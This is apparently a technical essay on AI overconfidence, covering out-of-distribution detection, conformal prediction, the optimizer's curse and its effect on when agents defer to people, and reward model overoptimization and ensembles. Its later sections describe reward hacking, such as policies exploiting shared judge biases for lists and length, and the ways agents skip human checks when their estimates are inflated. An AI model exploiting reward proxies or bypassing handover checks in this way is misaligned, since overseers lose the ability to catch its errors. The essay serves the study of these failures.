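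The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit, or to language models, because their attention layers aren't piecewise linear. But Hein and colleagues found a related problem in practice. They multiplied images of random noise by a constant until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back into the valid range. On all four image collections they tested, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

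Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, behave better. In these networks, each training example contributes to the scores, and it contributes less the farther it is from the input. Far from all the data, every score is close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal. Given the horse, such a network would be about 50% sure that it was a dog. The paper calls it an important open problem to prove a similar result for a class of neural networks.

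### Can a separate detector recognize foreign inputs?

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs unlike the training data, so that a system can abstain on them even when its classifier is confident. A density model seems well suited to this because it estimates how probable an input is, and the system can reject improbable ones.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that these models can assign higher probability density to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension and new CIFAR-10 images scored 3.464, where a lower score means higher density. A rule that rejected low-density inputs would therefore have rejected the CIFAR-10 images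 first. Averaging five models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

They explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with a similar average and less variation. A bell curve can reproduce the effect. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each number varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If it is then given images whose numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average log density rises by 3,072 × (1 − 0.25)/2 = 1,152, so a typical unfamiliar image has about 10⁵⁰⁰ times the density of a typical familiar one. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, images of a single constant color had the highest density of all.

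The bell-curve model describes its training data exactly and still fails to detect foreign inputs, so better training wouldn't fix this. Nalisnick and colleagues note that density models can detect foreign inputs if researchers use a different measure or include some outliers in training. Including outliers requires a fair idea of what the foreign inputs will look like.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no detector can work for everything without further assumptions. Their standard requires a learner that sees only familiar data to produce a detector that becomes nearly as good as the best available one for every unfamiliar distribution it might meet.

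When familiar and foreign inputs overlap, training a detector only on familiar inputs can't guarantee the lowest possible error rate. Suppose 10% of each kind are indistinguishable from some of the other kind, and a share α of all inputs is foreign. A detector that accepts the ambiguous inputs as familiar makes errors at a rate of 0.1α, and one that rejects them makes errors at a rate of 0.1(1 − α). Accepting them is better only if α is below one half, and α can't be estimated from training data that contain no foreign inputs.

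Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones, because any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and the inputs in a gap could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Fang and his co-authors proved this for detectors of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that it remains true with no limit on complexity, even when the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from one distribution to another.

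Both papers also give conditions under which detection works. If every foreign input is at least some fixed distance from every familiar one, and the space of inputs is bounded, a detector can learn to flag inputs that are too far from their nearest training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain further positive results for smooth distributions. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these, or because the tests use average cases.

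Under these conditions, a detector could learn to flag an agent's very strange plans, but harmful plans that closely resemble safe ones are harder to catch, and the theorems rule out a general guarantee.

### A guarantee that needs exchangeable data

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction, so it does not depend on the model's confidence being correct.

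Suppose a booking assistant predicts how guests will rate hotels from 0 to 100. Its developers take 99 bookings that they didn't use in training and record how far off each prediction was. The 90th smallest error is 12 points, so when the assistant predicts 80 for the next guest, it reports an interval from 68 to 92.

If the new booking is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is then a 90% chance that it is no larger than 12 points. More generally, for any chosen error rate α, the method produces a set C(X) that satisfies

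$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This holds for any model and any number of calibration examples. A bad model only makes the intervals wider. A handover rule could let the assistant book without asking only if the lower end of the interval is above 60.

The guarantee applies only on average over all inputs. It would still hold if the intervals were wrong for every guest who uses a wheelchair, as long as they were right for nine-tenths of guests overall. The assistant could then be confidently wrong about the same people every time.

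Shift weakens the average as well. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) notes that coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, drops below the promised level when more of the inputs come from a harder domain. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss by the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event:

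$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-d$$

If a fifth of the bookings now come from a new kind of guest, d is at most 0.2, and guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to no less than 70%. If all of them do, d can be 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound that depends on how much the pattern of errors changes, so coverage can hold if the model errs in the same way on new inputs.

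Developers can restore the guarantee if they know how the inputs have changed and the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the standard method, which weights each calibration example by the ratio of its probability density under the new distribution to its density under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that estimating these ratios is ill-posed when inputs have many dimensions, and that errors in the estimates void the guarantee.

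Another method adjusts its prediction intervals only after seeing each outcome, widening them after a miss and narrowing them after a success. This controls the long-run miss rate, but *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that a sudden, unforeseen shift can make the next interval almost certain to miss. An agent relying on that interval could take the irreversible action that the off switch was meant to prevent.

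### When the model chooses its own inputs

Suppose the booking assistant overrates 5% of hotels by 40 points and is within 12 points on the rest. An interval of 12 points either side of its prediction will contain the true rating for 95% of hotels. But if the assistant always books the hotel with the highest predicted rating, and the overrated hotels rank highest, the interval will miss the true rating of every hotel it books.

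Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation feedback covariate shift. The training data determine a model, which then determines the next inputs, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. Their main example is an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to design better ones.

The designed proteins differ from the training proteins but also depend on them. If a measurement error makes one training protein look unusually good, the model will score similar designs highly, so the error affects which proteins the engineer tests next. Conformal prediction usually assumes that new inputs don't depend on such errors.

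Their correction weights each example by

$$v(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ under the design procedure}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the training data}}$$

To account for this dependence, the method recomputes the design density, leaving out each training example in turn and adding the new protein with each possible outcome. The guarantee for the corrected intervals holds however strongly the design procedure favors high predictions, as long as it proposes only inputs that could have appeared in the training data.

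The method's intervals are wider as a result. In a simplified version with 99 calibration examples, each with a weight of 1, a new input has more than 10% of the total weight if it is more than 11 times as probable under the design procedure as in the training data. No finite interval can then guarantee 90% coverage, so the method returns an infinite one.

The experiments used a design rule that picks a protein x with probability proportional to exp(λμ(x)), where μ(x) is the predicted quality and λ sets how strongly the rule optimizes. In a first test, on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and reached at most 92.4%. The intervals widened as λ grew. When training data was scarce and λ was large, many intervals covered the whole range of possible brightness.

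A second test used the shell proteins of a virus that carries gene therapies. Coverage again stayed near 90%, but at the strongest setting, λ = 7, more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals. This is the right behavior for a handover rule, because the system would have to hand over more often as it optimizes harder.

In the fluorescence experiments, ignoring the dependence between old and new data and treating the designs as an ordinary shift often gave intervals that were too wide. That is safer than intervals that are too narrow, but the shortcut has no guarantee, and it still used the correct design density. Leaving out the weights altogether would be a more serious mistake.

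The protein engineer chose the design rule and can often compute both densities exactly, which many users of AI systems cannot do. Developers of an agent that writes plans or code would have to estimate these densities over a vast space of possible texts. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal guarantees extend in theory to any distribution, including those that an agent's own actions produce. The fully general method requires far too much computation to use, so the paper derives practical versions for particular kinds of feedback.

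The world can also react to the system. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies a controller whose intervals affect how it moves, which changes how others around it move and makes the intervals out of date. It recalibrates repeatedly until the two settle. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) works out how much data a similar problem requires. If L is the strength of the feedback, with L below 1, the excess error of one method shrinks roughly in proportion to

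$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^{3/2}\sqrt{n}}$$

To keep this error fixed, the number of examples n must therefore grow as 1/(1 − L)³. By this bound, feedback of strength 0.9 requires about 1,000 times as much data as no feedback.

### Inputs that drift and inputs that are chosen

Input drift doesn't depend on where a system is wrongly confident. A self-driving car encounters fog whether or not its software handles fog well, so its developers can estimate the risk from a sample of foggy days. But a system that uses its own predictions to select inputs makes some of its errors more common than they would be in any such sample.

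Hein and colleagues measured how large the difference can be. They gave their classifiers random noise images, then searched near each one for the image that made the classifier most confident, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested ordinary networks, networks trained to be unsure about random noise, and networks trained to be unsure about the results of a similar search. With ten classes, a completely uncertain classifier has a confidence of 0.10.

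| Training images | Network | Average confidence on random noise | Average confidence after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | Trained on random noise | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | Trained on searched noise | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on random noise | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on searched noise | 0.10 | 0.11 |

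The ordinary digit classifier gave a real digit higher confidence than a noise image 99.8% of the time before the search and 3.1% of the time after it. The second CIFAR-10 network would have passed any test on random noise, but the search found images that the network was almost certain about.

Training against the search worked much better, but less well against a different search, which altered real test images instead of noise. Against that second search, the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 network trained on searched noise was 0.63, and the digit network's was 0.85.

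These experiments searched directly for inputs that produce high confidence, whereas a planner normally searches for options with high predicted value. A planner will therefore find confident errors only to the extent that it is also wrongly sure about the options it overrates.

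## How does choosing the best-looking option create overconfidence?

A planner can become overconfident without searching for confident errors, because the highest of many noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In auctions it is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

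### How large is the overestimate?

Suppose an agent compares three plans that are all worth exactly 0, and its estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85. The average rises to about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

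The overestimate is smaller if some plans really are better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had made the overestimate in this case look too small. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54, not by 0.22 as first printed.

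*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives a short proof of an upper limit that holds whatever the true values are. The overestimate of the chosen plan is that plan's own error, which can't exceed the largest error among all K plans. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal curve with standard deviation s, the largest error is on average at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

The overestimate grows very slowly with the number of plans compared. If the errors are normally distributed, the agent would have to compare about two million plans to double the overestimate it gets from comparing 100.

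An agent that considers only one plan can have the same problem if it acts only when the plan looks good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the example of a change whose true effect is −1, measured with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The measurement is positive 16% of the time, and in those cases it is too high by 1.53 on average. Acting whenever the estimated value is positive therefore selects for overestimates.

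Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. The final test score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

### Why a correct Bayesian is immune

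Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to combine the estimates with a prior before choosing. Write Uᵢ for the true value of plan i, and Ûᵢ for its posterior mean given all the scores. Suppose the agent uses any rule to pick a plan j from the scores. Once the scores are known, so is j, and the expected value of plan j is Ûⱼ. Averaging over all possible scores gives

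$$\mathbb{E}[U_j - \hat U_j] = 0$$

Picking the plan with the highest posterior mean is one such rule, so it causes no disappointment on average, however many plans the agent compares. Picking the plan with the highest raw score does not guarantee this, because raw scores are unbiased for a given true value, but the agent knows the scores and not the true values.

If the true values and the errors are both normal, the posterior mean is

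$$\hat U = m + \lambda\,(S - m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of scores}}$$

where S is the score and m is the average value of all plans. The correction pulls every score toward the average, and it pulls harder when more of the variation is noise. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), an agent that skips it overestimates the best of N plans by

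$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\; m_N$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables.

When all the scores are equally noisy, the correction leaves their ranking unchanged, so the agent picks the same plan. Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. An agent that only chooses a plan may lose nothing by ignoring the curse. But an agent that also decides whether to ask a person before acting uses the estimate itself, and is less likely to ask if the estimate is too high.

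### What this does to deference

None of these papers applies the curse to deference, but we can calculate the effect. Suppose an agent has 100 plans whose true values are normal with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, so a plan picked at random is harmful 84% of the time. The agent's scores add independent normal noise with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, and the highest of them is on average

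$$-1 + \sqrt{2}\times 2.51 \approx 2.55$$

An agent that takes this score at face value believes the plan is worth 2.55, with a standard deviation of 1, so it estimates a 0.5% chance of harm. By the rule derived earlier, it asks a person only if that person's error rate is below E[U⁻]/E|U|, which is 0.0017/2.55, or about 0.07%.

A Bayesian agent with the correct prior and noise model moves the score halfway back toward −1. It values the same plan at 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and estimates a 14% chance of harm. Its threshold is 0.049/0.87, or about 5.6%, so it will consult a person who errs 1% of the time, while the first agent will act without asking. By the correct figures, the first agent loses 0.04 by not asking this person, about 5% of the plan's value. The loss is modest because the harms in this example are mild.

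| Plans compared | Average best score | What that plan is worth | Error rate tolerated at face value | Error rate a correct Bayesian tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.09 | 4.6% | 42% |
| 100 | 2.55 | 0.77 | 0.07% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.58 | 1.29 | 0.001% | 0.7% |

The correct Bayesian also becomes less willing to ask as it searches more plans, and rightly, because the best of 1,000 plans really is better than the best of 10. But the other agent's tolerance falls much faster. It is about a ninth of the Bayesian's with 10 plans and about a six-hundredth with 1,000.

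### When the correction itself is wrong

Immunity depends on having the right prior and noise model, though some mistakes are easy to detect. If the agent in the example believed that the average plan was worth 0 instead of −1, it would tolerate an error rate of only 0.8%. But it could notice that its 100 scores averaged about −1 and correct its prior.

A mistake about the noise is harder to find. The agent can tell from the scores that their total variance is 2, but not how much of it is noise. Suppose it attributes 1.75 to real differences between plans and 0.25 to noise. This split fits the scores exactly as well as the true one. The agent then values the best plan at 2.10, with a standard deviation of 0.47, and asks only a person who errs less than about twice in ten million decisions. It is far less willing to ask than the agent that made no correction, because it has reduced its standard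 deviation more than its estimate.

An agent could make this mistake by scoring each plan several times and treating the variation between repeats as the noise. *Decision System Engineering* specifies that the relevant variance is that of the whole error, including any part that stays the same every time. If a scorer always overrates long reports, repeating the scoring won't reveal that error.

The problem was easier in Hu and Tang's work with language models, because the noise came from using a small sample of questions and could be estimated from the answers. With 16 questions, the average measured advantage of the winning rewrites was 5.0 points too high. Shrinking the measured advantages brought their average within 0.6 points of the true value, although the amount of shrinkage was imprecise in any single run. A Bayesian rule for accepting rewrites did not produce better final instructions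 than keeping whatever scored best. As in Gelman's account, the correction improved the estimate more than it improved the choice.

Online experiments have a similar problem when companies use the same data to pick a winning product change and to measure its benefit. Mudd et al. (2025) propose a Bayesian correction designed to be less sensitive to the choice of prior. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues, however, that Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is poorly understood. That objection seems right for an agent considering unprecedented plans, because it has no record of similar plans from which to learn a prior or how noisy its estimates are.

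### When does more search stop helping?

With independent normal errors, more search keeps finding better plans, although the score rises faster than the value. This can change if very large errors are too common. An error X is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the average true value of the selected options changes as the required score rises without limit. They assumed that the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and the true values have no upper bound, the average true value of the selected options also rises without limit. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the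 true values, that average falls back to the average true value of all the options.

To see why, suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an error exceeds x with probability 1/x².

| Plans compared | Best true value, above the average | Typical size of the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,000 |

With a million plans, the top-scoring plan is the one with the largest error. Its score is almost entirely error, and its true value is essentially that of a plan picked at random. In the deference example, that value would be −1, so the search would produce an enormous score but gain nothing.

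A correct Bayesian is immune here too, but it no longer prefers the plan with the highest score. Suppose the noise in that example is unchanged for 99% of plans, but has a standard deviation of 10 for the other 1% because the scorer malfunctions. (This noise is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it has a similar effect on moderately high scores.) A plan that scores 2.55 has an expected value of 0.72. A plan that scores 6 has an expected value of about −0.9, because there is a 99.6% chance that the scorer has malfunctioned. An agent that hadn't considered malfunctions would value the second plan at 2.5. It would carry out that plan without consulting anyone who makes mistakes more often than about once in 70,000 decisions.

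Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. Developers use these learned scorers in place of human judgment when they train a language model or choose among its answers. The scores of typical answers looked roughly normal, and a search for text with extreme scores found only small gains. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, though the models had at most 7 billion parameters and a stronger search might have found larger gains.

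Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety if they depend on the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Plans within one standard deviation of the average get scores with a normal error of standard deviation 2, and all other plans get exact scores. The error averages zero at every true value. But among plans that score above 5, the mediocre ones outnumber the excellent ones by nearly 20,000 to 1, so raising the required score brings the average true value back to zero.

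Dependence can also make search harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider normal true values with variance a and normal errors with variance b and covariance c between the two. When both averages are zero and the agent accepts only scores above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps this multiplier positive. If the errors vary more than the true values, the multiplier can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the true value falls by a quarter of a point, on average, for each extra point of score. High scores then come mainly from large errors, which tend to go with bad plans. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing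 a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

### Reward models under search

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

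For best-of-N, they fitted the gold score with

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with N up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

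The optimizer's curse with independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because it predicts that the gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are dependent, since answers with high errors may have features that people dislike. The two explanations are compatible. Because the gold model is a stand-in for what people want, the experiments leave out any difference between the two.

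The current statistical account attributes the fall to making decisions with a misspecified model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that a reward model's average error matters less than its error on the answers that optimization selects. Those answers may have been rare or absent in the preference data, so a reward model can predict held-out human comparisons well and still fail when used to select answers. Drawing more candidates makes such failures more likely.

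How much search is worthwhile depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If K = d² is the amount of optimization, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, the true gain is at most

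$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise this limit, and more data raises it only slowly. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by about 37%. In experiments over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score closely followed the predicted square root of ln M.

Their proof that the limit is nearly attainable uses the posterior mean of the true reward as the proxy, so the average score of the chosen answers equals their average true reward, however hard the policy optimizes. The correct Bayesian planner likewise does not overestimate on average. An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee, and it usually gives a single number without an error bar. An agent that treats that number as the human's utility has no uncertainty that would give it a reason to ask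 a fallible person. Liu and colleagues suggest averaging several reward models or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, but a penalty helps only if the measured uncertainty is high for the answers that the reward model overrates.

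## Can an uncertainty penalty withstand search?

An uncertainty penalty lowers each option's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it:

$$\text{penalized score} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The constant λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose λ is 1, and an agent scores plan A at 5 with an uncertainty of 3, and plan B at 4 with an uncertainty of 0.5. The penalized scores are 2 and 3.5, so the agent picks B. Researchers call this pessimism, and some propose it as a route to corrigibility. The penalty counters the optimizer's curse if the options that a search overrates also have high measured uncertainty. If the agent wrongly put A's uncertainty at 0.5 too, it would pick A, and a rule requiring it to hand over control when uncertainty is high wouldn't stop it.

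### Several judges in place of one

Since an ordinary reward model has no error bar, developers usually measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. They used Gao and colleagues' setup with a "gold" reward model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, neither the lowest score nor the penalized mean led to overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

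The penalty worked less well in reinforcement learning, where it reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until Coste and his co-authors added a small second penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without an ensemble, that second penalty had to be 20 times as large, and it then reduced performance considerably.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules follow from one formula. If r is the reward, treated as uncertain, the pessimistic score is

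$$-\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero. For a normally distributed belief, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten judges give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the lowest score is −2, and the formula with β = 1 gives −0.46. But if all ten judges give the answer a 2, the formula gives 2 for every β. None of these rules penalizes an answer on which the judges agree.

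In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found answers on which reward models agree and are wrong. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but their scores diverged on answers that a search had optimized, especially if the models came from different pretraining runs.

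Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked best. In one summarization test, the answers they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. The plain mean usually did about as well as the mean minus the standard deviation.

But some errors survived in every ensemble. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The models in each ensemble shared these biases, so their scores didn't diverge on the answers that exploited them. Eisenstein and his co-authors point out that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers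 but underestimate it far from the training data. The classifiers that all labeled a horse as a dog had the same problem.

Their conclusion is less hopeful than Coste and colleagues', perhaps because they trained on human judgments. Human raters may have habits, such as favoring lists or long summaries, that every reward model learns. The random label flips that Coste and colleagues used don't favor either.

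### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that an ensemble can reveal from those it can't. For a given question, they write judge j's score for answer a as

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)$$

where q(a) is the answer's quality, b_j is how generous the judge is on this question, and e_j(a) is an error that varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the candidates. Generosity doesn't affect which answer wins. The error does, and in the simplest case it has two independent parts:

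$$e_j(a) = c(a) + u_j(a)$$

The first part, c(a), is the common-mode error, which is the same for every judge. The second belongs to judge j alone. If J judges are equally generous, then

$$\text{variance of the mean error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Averaging scores from more judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but not that of the common-mode error. Disagreement measures only the individual errors, because the common-mode error adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't change the differences between them.

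Perhaps a cleverer statistic than disagreement could detect the common-mode error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, unless one adds outside evidence or further assumptions. Take any function h(a) that averages zero over the candidates. For example, if half the answers contain lists, h could be +1 for those answers and −1 for the rest. Now compare two possible worlds. In the first, an answer's quality is q and judge j's error is e_j. In the second, its quality is q + h and the error is e_j − h. The scores in the second world are

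$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j$$

which are the scores in the first. The errors still average zero, so both worlds fit the assumptions equally well. Any statistic computed from the scores has the same value in both, but the common-mode error differs by h. The scores therefore can't determine it.

If five judges all score answers with lists two points higher, the lists may really make the answers two points better, or they may add nothing and all five judges may overrate them. Finding out requires an independent check of the answers. A person could do that, but a handover rule based on disagreement brings her in only when the judges disagree, so she won't check these answers.

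Developers often check judges against a stronger model instead of a person. Afrin and Shihab show that this can overstate how much error the judges share. If the stronger model has independent errors with variance τ², every judge will appear to share an extra error with that variance. Two reference models with independent errors would solve the problem, but such pairs may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab's two reference models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

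### How much does another judge add?

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The mean of J judges then has an error variance of

$$\frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

so the panel is worth J_eff independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. More judges of the same kind can never raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, a panel of four reward models from three model families was also worth about 1.5 judges. They cite a similar result by Kohli (2026), in which nine leading models from seven families were worth about two.

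They then let a search choose the answer with the highest mean score among K candidates. If the mean error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal curve's, the chosen answer's score exceeds its quality on average by at most

$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where b̄ is the judges' average generosity. The proof works like that of the earlier limit on the optimizer's curse. The table applies the formula to judges with σ = 1 and b̄ = 0.

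| Panel | Average disagreement | Highest possible average overstatement, 100 candidates | The same, 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | None | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Five independent judges | 0.80 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The five correlated judges disagree less than half as much as the five independent ones, but their limit is nearly twice as high. A penalty proportional to disagreement would therefore be smaller for the correlated panel, even though its errors are larger.

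*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result for training. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, training on the models' average approaches the result of training on the true reward as more models are added, but reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for combining the scores of five judges. Each rule picked one of 32 answers to each of 120 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The uncertainty penalty picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the plain mean for 12 and the best single judge for 9. No rule reliably beat the plain mean. This was a weak test of the penalty, because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, and most problems had no correct answer to pick. Adding judges reliably reduced the overstatement.

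### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

An agent can also measure uncertainty by how unusual an answer is for a single reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted this idea from "curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching states it predicts badly. Their method, caution, penalizes bad prediction instead.

The method starts with a frozen reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. A small second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for typical answers from the language model. Its prediction error is low on answers like the ones it practiced on and tends to be higher on unusual ones. For a question x and an answer y, the penalized score is

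$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score, T is its list of numbers and P is the predictor's attempt to reproduce them. The predictor needs no human labels, and developers don't have to train several reward models.

Yu and his co-authors trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K's training problems. They then had a 3-billion-parameter language model write 512 answers to each test question, and used each of three methods to select one. They repeated the test on two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks), without retraining the predictor.

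| Questions | Accuracy with reward model alone | With reward minus penalty | With penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell by 7.7 points as the number of candidates grew, while accuracy with the penalty peaked at 82.6% and fell by only 1.5 points. This is the best evidence here that a penalty can make a larger search useful.

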